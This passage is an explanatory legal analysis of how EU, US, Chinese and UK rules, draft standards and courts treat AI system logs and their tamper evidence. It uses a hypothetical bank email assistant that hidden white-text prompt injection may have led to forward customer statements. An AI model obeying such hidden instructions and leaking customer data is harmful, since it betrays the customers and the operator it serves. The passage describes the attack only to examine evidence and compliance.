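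After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Read literally, the text restricts only investigations that involve altering the system. Taylor Wessing reads it as restricting any such alteration. The difference matters if an attack is still under way and the bank wants to install a new guardrail within the hour. The safest course is to save a copy of the affected version, tell the authorities, and then make the change.

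This is the closest the Act comes to protecting evidence about a particular attack, but it protects the system and does not expressly cover the log. An operator that had already given a hash of its configuration to an outside party could show that the saved copy was the version in use before the incident.

### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The postponement covers the duties on logs, robustness and access.

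The amendment did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incidents, which are in a different chapter. But these articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the incident duties probably have little practical effect.

If an operator put a system into service before the relevant date, the Act will apply only after a significant change in the system's design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Even if the bank's assistant had been assessing loan applicants on 12 October 2026, Article 12 would not have required a log of that day. The bank could also argue for years afterwards about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

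Some of the amendments already apply. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, now supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, such as Grok within X. It can inspect premises, seal records and demand explanations. It can also order an operator to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Like the Commission's earlier order to X, such an order would not make edits to the records detectable. An operator that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

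Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major modification, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

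This may be the most important EU rule now in force for evidence about manipulation. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, even when users try to get around the safeguards. A log of refusals could help a provider show this, but the provider would also need test results and records of how it dealt with reported failures, since the safeguards must include correcting misuse.

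The ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it would not cover many of the images of people in underwear or bikinis that AI Forensics counted in the Grok scandal.

### Does Article 12 require tamper-evident logs?

The text doesn't require logs to be protected against later changes, though companies that sell logging software often say it does. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or timestamps, and an ordinary database can record events automatically.

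Some lawyers and engineers reply that other duties make tamper-evident logs prudent. A provider must show the authorities that its system complies, and a log that its own staff could have rewritten is weak evidence. Article 15 also requires providers to deal with attacks. An intruder who manipulates the assistant may try to erase the traces, and a hash chain could help reveal the erasure. After an incident, an outside timestamp would help an honest provider rebut suspicions that it had altered the log.

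The opposing argument is that access controls may be enough. The bank could send its logs to a separate system that the assistant's administrators cannot access, block deletion until the retention period ends, and record everyone who opens the files. This would meet many companies' needs without signing keys or an outside service. The Act generally requires measures appropriate to the system, and an authority that doubts a log can question staff or look for copies elsewhere.

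Opponents of a strict reading of Article 12 are right that an operator with ordinary, well-protected logs doesn't break the law merely because it has no Merkle tree. But logs protected only by access controls are weaker evidence, because the supervisor must still trust the bank, whose management decides who gets access. Hashes and outside timestamps require so few resources that an operator expecting to rely on its log in a dispute would be unwise to omit them.

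The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, does little to change this. A high-risk AI system that meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start in December 2027 and include protecting stored data from changes the user has not authorised. That protection doesn't help the supervisor if the bank is the user and its management orders the change.

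### The two draft standards

Two technical standards under development could settle some of what the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard written to fit Article 12. The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements.

*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists the events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, and actions by human overseers. It also lists potential attacks as triggers during ordinary operation and adversarial attacks as triggers for automated monitoring. Both triggers depend on something recognising the attack, so the bank's email might be logged only as an ordinary request.

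The provider chooses which events to log according to risk, and may record more often during a cyberattack. It has to explain its criteria in the technical documentation, justify the accuracy of the timestamps and specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. These explanations would help a supervisor, who could more easily challenge a message without a log entry if the bank's documents committed it to logging every outgoing message.

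*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, mentions log entries containing error codes, their severity, recovery attempts, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These are useful for diagnosing a breakdown but less suited to proving that a system resisted manipulation, because an assistant that ignores an attack and answers the customer produces no error.

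VDE also summarises the rules on storage and access. Operators should keep logs long-term only where law or regulation requires it, and those logs need durable storage and secure backups. Rules must set who can read, write or delete entries. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and delete them when they are no longer needed.

The 2025 draft is fairly weak on tampering. It requires an organisation to identify its integrity and confidentiality requirements and protect the information, but the organisation decides what those requirements are, subject to any applicable law. The draft lists checking the data for tampering as a step that logging "can" include, which in a standard means that the step is possible but not required. An operator could probably follow these clauses with access controls alone.

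The European draft may be stricter. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is close to the supervisor's question about which assistant answered the email.

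CEN, one of the European standards bodies, also adopts a definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain establishes neither. If the final standard requires integrity in this sense, a vendor's tamper-evident log will need separate checks for false and missing entries to meet it.

The draft has a clause on log protection and bases how long logs must be kept on the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the operator must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Stolen bank statements may turn up in a fraud case a year later, so the Act's six-month minimum could be too short for logs of such a theft.

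Neither standard gives operators legal protection yet. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume the system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless evidence shows otherwise. Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this presumption would come through the European standard, which maps its clauses to the Act. In June, the international standard had just reached its final draft and the European one had entered its public enquiry.

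There is no sign that either standard has come out since. An undated entry from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that tracks standards, still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, although ISO could publish it at short notice. The European standard is due out on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. Any delay would leave providers little time to adapt, and the Commission must still cite the standard before the presumption of conformity applies.

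### Rules outside the high-risk regime

The EU has a separate code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant. Signing it is voluntary, though the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models who sign it commit to using safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and other deliberate attacks, and to keeping documentation of their safety work for ten years. The code's transparency chapter also calls for signatories to protect their documentation from unintended alterations, but that wording would not cover deliberate ones. None of this requires a model's maker to log each attack or to give the bank a record of it.

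California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they assess catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the threat of penalties strengthens their self-certification. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are about catastrophic harm, so the theft of a set of bank statements would fall far below their thresholds.

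As passed, Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, required deployers to assess the risk of discrimination and keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using the system. These assessments describe a system but don't log what it did. Lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and took up a replacement this year, so a lender should check the current statute before relying on these terms.

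Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to log the operation of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. This applies to AI services because they run on networks. Under rules on labelling AI content, in force since September 2025, a provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but must then keep logs with information about the recipient for at least six months. Both periods match the EU's minimum, and China's duties already apply. These duties make it likely that a record exists, but they don't require one that an outsider could check for edits.

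Financial supervisors address the bank's situation most directly. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned that the many steps an AI agent takes can make its results hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decisions, restrict what agents may do, store prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when. These practices would cover several of the most useful fields in the bank's record, but FINRA presented them as practices to consider and created no new duties.

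For a bank in the EU, the strongest existing logging duty comes from rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) that don't mention AI. Since January 2025, financial firms have had to protect their logs against tampering and deletion, detect failures of their logging systems, and synchronise their clocks with a reliable source. These rules could cover the email assistant even though Article 12 doesn't. They require firms to protect their logs, which access controls can do, but not to prove to an outsider that the protection worked.

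| Rule | Duty | Retention | Integrity requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can log relevant events automatically | Set by Articles 19 and 26 | None stated | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control | At least six months, unless other law differs | None stated | As for Article 12 |
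| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems resist attacks | None stated | Protects the system; doesn't mention logs | As for Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report and investigate serious incidents | None stated | No alteration that could affect the evaluation before authorities know | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably with the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, ban on certain sexual images | Providers have reasonable and adequate safeguards | None stated | None for logs | 2 December 2026 |
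| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories document safety work and safeguards | Ten years | Protection from unintended alterations, in the transparency chapter | Voluntary; underlying duties since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety documents and report incidents | Five years for unredacted versions | None for logs; ban on misleading statements | 1 January 2026 |
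| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers report incidents within 72 hours | No period for interaction logs | None for logs | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 law as passed | Deployers assess discrimination risks | At least three years after last use | None stated | Postponed to 30 June 2026; replacement taken up in 2026 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators log operations and security incidents | At least six months | No tamper evidence required | 1 June 2017 |
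| China, labelling rules | Providers log requests for unlabelled content | At least six months | No tamper evidence required | 1 September 2025 |
| FINRA's suggestions on AI | Brokers consider tracking agents, prompts, outputs and versions | No new period | None | Published December 2025; not binding |
| EU, DORA | Financial firms log relevant events in their computer systems | The firm sets a period | Protection against tampering and deletion | 17 January 2025 |

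## How do regulators and courts judge electronic records?

No regulator, court or auditor had accepted an Evidence Pack in the refusal-events draft's format when Kamimura updated the draft on 24 October 2026, and no later acceptance is known. Nobody seems to have rejected one either, but there may have been none to submit, since no outside implementation is known.

In a 2018 copyright case in China, the plaintiff had hired a service to save a copy of a webpage and store its hash on public blockchains. The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted the evidence only after examining whether the service was independent and how it had captured the page. Under general rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, a court can treat data that match a hash on a blockchain as unaltered since the hash was stored, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the other side gives reasons to doubt that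 the data were true before then, the court has to examine that separately.

No such precedent exists for AI logs, so the bank has to work from older rules on electronic records. Several of them wouldn't apply to a mortgage department, but they give a fair idea of what officials expect.

### Admissibility, weight and compliance

Vendors of logging software often advertise evidence that will stand up in court, as if that settled the matter. A court may have to make three separate decisions about a record:

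- Admissibility: may the court consider the record at all?
- Weight: how strongly does the record support the claim?
- Compliance: do the facts show that the operator met its legal duty?

Suppose a customer sues the bank over stolen statements, and the bank produces its log entry for 12 October. The judge may admit the entry because an engineer testifies that it came from the assistant's log. The jury may still give it little weight, since the bank wrote the software that selects what to log. Even if the jury believes the entry, the bank may have broken its duty to protect customer data by letting the assistant send mail to any address.

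Admissibility is rarely an obstacle with a regulator. In formal hearings, for example, US agencies may generally accept any documentary evidence that is relevant and not repetitive. The bank's supervisor can consider even an ordinary spreadsheet. Hashes and outside timestamps mostly help the bank's records carry more weight as evidence.

### Stockbrokers' records

US stockbrokers have had to follow detailed rules on electronic storage since 1997. Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would apply if the bank owned a US brokerage that used the same assistant to answer investors' emails. Until 2023, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now choose between two methods:

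- Unalterable storage: nobody can overwrite or erase a record before its retention period ends.
- A full audit trail: people can change a record, but the system keeps every change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the name of the person responsible. The broker must be able to re-create the original.

If an employee tried to change the October entry from "forwarded" to "blocked", unalterable storage would prevent the change. An audit trail would keep both versions and record the employee's name. A Merkle tree alone could reveal the change but would not prevent it or preserve the original word, so a brokerage that bought only a tamper-evident log would not meet the rule.

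The SEC's rule is also weaker because it doesn't require the broker to deposit a fingerprint of its records with an outside party. It does require a named executive or an outside firm to promise the SEC access to the records, which helps if the broker stops cooperating.

Brokers generally have to keep business emails for three years. This rule would cover the attacker's email, if it looked like an ordinary enquiry, and the assistant's reply. Whether it would cover the guardrail's decision or the version of the model is less clear. A brokerage that destroyed the encryption keys for its emails after 90 days would break the rule, even if the hashes still matched.

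The SEC's largest recent record-keeping cases have concerned missing records, not altered ones. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage agreed to pay $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not kept those messages. Every email in its official archive could have been genuine, but the archive was still incomplete. An operator has much the same problem if its staff use a chatbot that isn't logged.

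### Drug and medical records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule, 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records that drug and device makers must keep. If a drug company used the bank's assistant to handle emails about side effects, Part 11 would require a secure, automatic audit trail showing the date and time people created, changed or deleted records. Corrections must not obscure earlier entries. The company must keep the trail for as long as the records themselves and let the FDA inspect it.

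Part 11 also requires validation, which means the company must establish that the system works accurately and reliably and can detect invalid or altered records. Validation matters for the bank because it addresses a weakness that hashes don't address, which is that an entry may have been wrong from the start.

To validate its logger, the bank could send the assistant 150 emails that make a test version forward dummy statements, and check that the log records the forwarding every time. If it does, the 95% upper bound on the share of forwardings that the logger misses is about 2%, by the formula for clean records. Now suppose the supervisor thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or did not forward statements on 12 October, and reads an entry that reports no forwarding. If the logger reports this correctly whenever nothing left the bank, and wrongly in 2% of forwardings, the probability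 that nothing left rises to

1 / (1 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

If the logger missed 40% of forwardings, the probability would rise only to 1 / (1 + 0.40), or about 71%. An outside timestamp on the entry would be equally valid in both cases.

The calculation assumes an honest bank whose logger has bugs. It also applies only to the version the bank tested, so the bank has to repeat the test when it changes the assistant or the logger.

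In guidance from 2018, the FDA described a way of cheating that would be easy to copy in AI security. Some laboratories tested a real drug sample, called it a trial, and decided whether to do an official test only after seeing the result. The official records were accurate, but the laboratories had chosen which tests to make official. A bank does the same thing if it runs an attack on its AI assistant privately, fixes the prompt until the assistant resists, and then records an official test. The FDA says drug makers must keep all the data and give a scientific reason for leaving any out.

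The FDA has enforced Part 11 less strictly than its text suggests. In 2003 it announced that it would generally not enforce several of the rule's requirements, including those on validation and audit trails, as long as companies followed the underlying drug and device rules.

### Qualified timestamps and ledgers in the EU

EU law goes further by setting presumptions that courts must apply. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, a "qualified" provider is one that a national authority has approved and entered on a public list. Courts must presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data attached to it are intact. Since 2024 the regulation has also covered electronic ledgers, and courts must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right chronological order.

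A presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the bank has a qualified timestamp for R from 18:00 on 12 October, a customer who believes the bank obtained it later has to produce evidence of that. With an ordinary timestamp, the bank has to prove that the time is right. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, so the difference affects how much weight the timestamp carries more than whether it is admitted.

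| Question about 12 October | Qualified timestamp on R | Qualified ledger containing R |
|---|---|---|
| Has R changed since? | Presumed unchanged | Presumed unchanged |
| When did R exist? | By the stated date and time | The order of entries is presumed correct |
| Was the email's entry in the log behind R? | No presumption; the bank needs an inclusion proof | No presumption; the bank needs an inclusion proof |
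| Did the assistant really forward nothing? | No presumption | No presumption |
| Did the log include every email? | No presumption | No presumption |

The presumption of integrity covers only the hash the bank submitted, so a court that accepts R still has to check the inclusion proof, probably with help from an expert. The presumed order is only the order of registration, so if the bank's software held back an entry for six hours, the ledger would correctly show it in the later position.

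A vendor may call its service a "ledger" or its timestamps "trusted" without being qualified, and an unqualified service doesn't give the bank the presumption. The bank can check the public lists before it pays.

### Getting the log into a US court

US federal courts set a low initial standard under Federal Rule of Evidence 901: the bank needs enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log is what the bank claims it is. It can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. According to the essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, critics object that this option confuses authenticity with reliability. The committee's adviser has warned that abolishing it could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

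Two provisions added in 2017 can let the bank submit a written certificate instead of having its engineer testify in court. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate records under Rule 902(13), or that a copy is faithful to the original under Rule 902(14), usually because the hashes match. That person may be the bank's own employee, so even a cryptographic log can enter the case based on the organisation's own attestation.

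A certificate under Rule 902(13) may not be enough to get a log accepted as reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, cites an official note on the rule, under which a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

The bank may also face a hearsay objection. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as true, and courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The rule generally does not cover entries that software writes by itself. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth image was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from GPS coordinates. The court said that a marker placed and labelled by a person would have been hearsay.

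In the bank's record, the list of tool calls is automatic, but the later finding of 3 November, in which the security team classed the white text as prompt injection, is a human statement. The court could still admit it under the exception for business records if somebody with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event and the bank routinely makes and keeps such records. The opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the circumstances were untrustworthy.

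The exception is poorly suited to records made with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a statement that a railway took from a train driver two days after an accident, because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. A summary that the bank wrote in March for its supervisor would be open to the same objection. The bank is safer if its security team records a finding for every suspicious email, whether or not anyone is likely to ask about it.

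### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Suppose no employee examined the email, and a classifier produced the entry "prompt injection, score 0.94". If a human analyst gave that opinion in court, the judge would first check the analyst's methods under Rule 702, which covers expert testimony. It isn't clear that the same check applies when a party submits only the program's output.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. After public comments, the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, required notice to the other side and normally required an expert witness. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

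The draft would not affect most of the bank's log, because reporting that a server sent a message takes no expertise. For the classifier's score, the committee's draft note suggests considering whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. A regulator could sensibly ask the same questions.

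The rule is not close to taking effect. The committee declined to advance it on 7 May 2026, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it did the same in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

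The committee has also kept a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to offer evidence of the fabrication. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. A timestamped hash of the email from October would help the bank meet that standard, but only by showing that nobody fabricated the email after the timestamp. The committee sees little urgency because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

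### The Post Office and Horizon

Courts in England and Wales trusted computer records too readily when they relied on Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis of Horizon's figures, according to the Law Gazette.

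Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. The Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, because prosecutions could fail on technicalities. Parliament repealed the section, and criminal courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that no such presumption replaced the equivalent rule for civil cases, so the bank could not rely on one if a customer sued.

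The presumption was hard to rebut because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and in 2019 such records helped the High Court conclude that the original Horizon system had not been "remotely robust". The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data from a distance without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest.

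Tamper evidence would have solved only part of this problem. Horizon had an audit archive with digital seals, which are similar to the hashes in a verifiable log. The seals could reveal later changes to the archive, but not wrong figures that a bug had produced before they were archived. A better design would have given each subpostmaster a signed copy of every day's transactions. A subpostmaster accused of theft could then have pointed to a transaction in Horizon's records that was missing from the branch's copy. But bugs that corrupted both copies would still have gone unnoticed.

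For AI logs, this is a strong reason to ask for more than the log. A supervisor who receives the bank's October entries should also request the fault reports for the logging software, the list of people who could write to the log and any entries they made by hand. If the bank's customers can't get the same material, a presumption in favour of the log would put them in the subpostmasters' position.

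### Reform of the presumption

Reform has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026, a group of peers proposed to abolish the presumption. Their amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

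Successive governments have objected that nearly every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a change could delay prosecutions (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes ministers from both main parties). Lord Arbuthnot, one of the campaigners, replied that other countries manage. He cited a letter from the minister, which said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols. The amendment's wording also addresses much of the objection, since most computer evidence would go unchallenged.

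The peers withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated, according to Lord Arbuthnot, that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He complained that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament).

The rules have changed little so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, aimed at encouraging compliance with existing conditions. But the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. According to the minutes in the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that procedural rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law.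 The presumption about computers is also common law, so abolishing it probably requires an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

Bringing back section 69 would not be enough for AI, because an assistant can be technically "working properly" and still obey a hidden instruction. Probable Futures, an academic project, considers both the old section and the presumption outdated because courts now receive uncertain outputs from probabilistic systems.

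### How investigators obtain and test records

Most disputes about an AI log will probably begin with a demand from a regulator, long before any trial. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a procedure in which a company that has answered such a demand can still respond to Ofcom's provisional decision before the final one. Good records would help the company correct a mistake in the provisional decision, such as a claim that its safeguard was off on a certain day.

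Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can look beyond what a company chooses to send. It can watch a test of the company's systems remotely, interview staff and appoint an outside expert to write a report. At a bank, an investigator with similar powers could have an engineer send a harmless email through the bank's AI assistant and trace how the log records it. The investigator may learn more about how the logger works from ten minutes of this than from many valid inclusion proofs.

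Investigators can also compare a company's answer with its earlier answers or with records it doesn't control. Inconsistencies can lead to fines even without proof of bad faith. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million under an earlier law for inaccurate data about the use of its parental controls, although TikTok had reported the error. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 1% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Individuals can go to prison for deliberately destroying or altering information that Ofcom has demanded.

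These penalties cover omissions as well as edits, so if the bank wrongly told its supervisor that the October log was complete, the supervisor would not need to prove that anyone had tampered with it.

The bank must also stop deleting records early enough. The Commission explicitly ordered X to preserve records about Grok, but in US civil cases the duty to preserve evidence begins as soon as a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the bank loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the bank meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the bank, or decide the case against it.

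The software that destroys encryption keys therefore needs a way to suspend its schedule for particular records, such as the email in which the security team found white text on 3 November. The bank should log who suspended the schedule and when.
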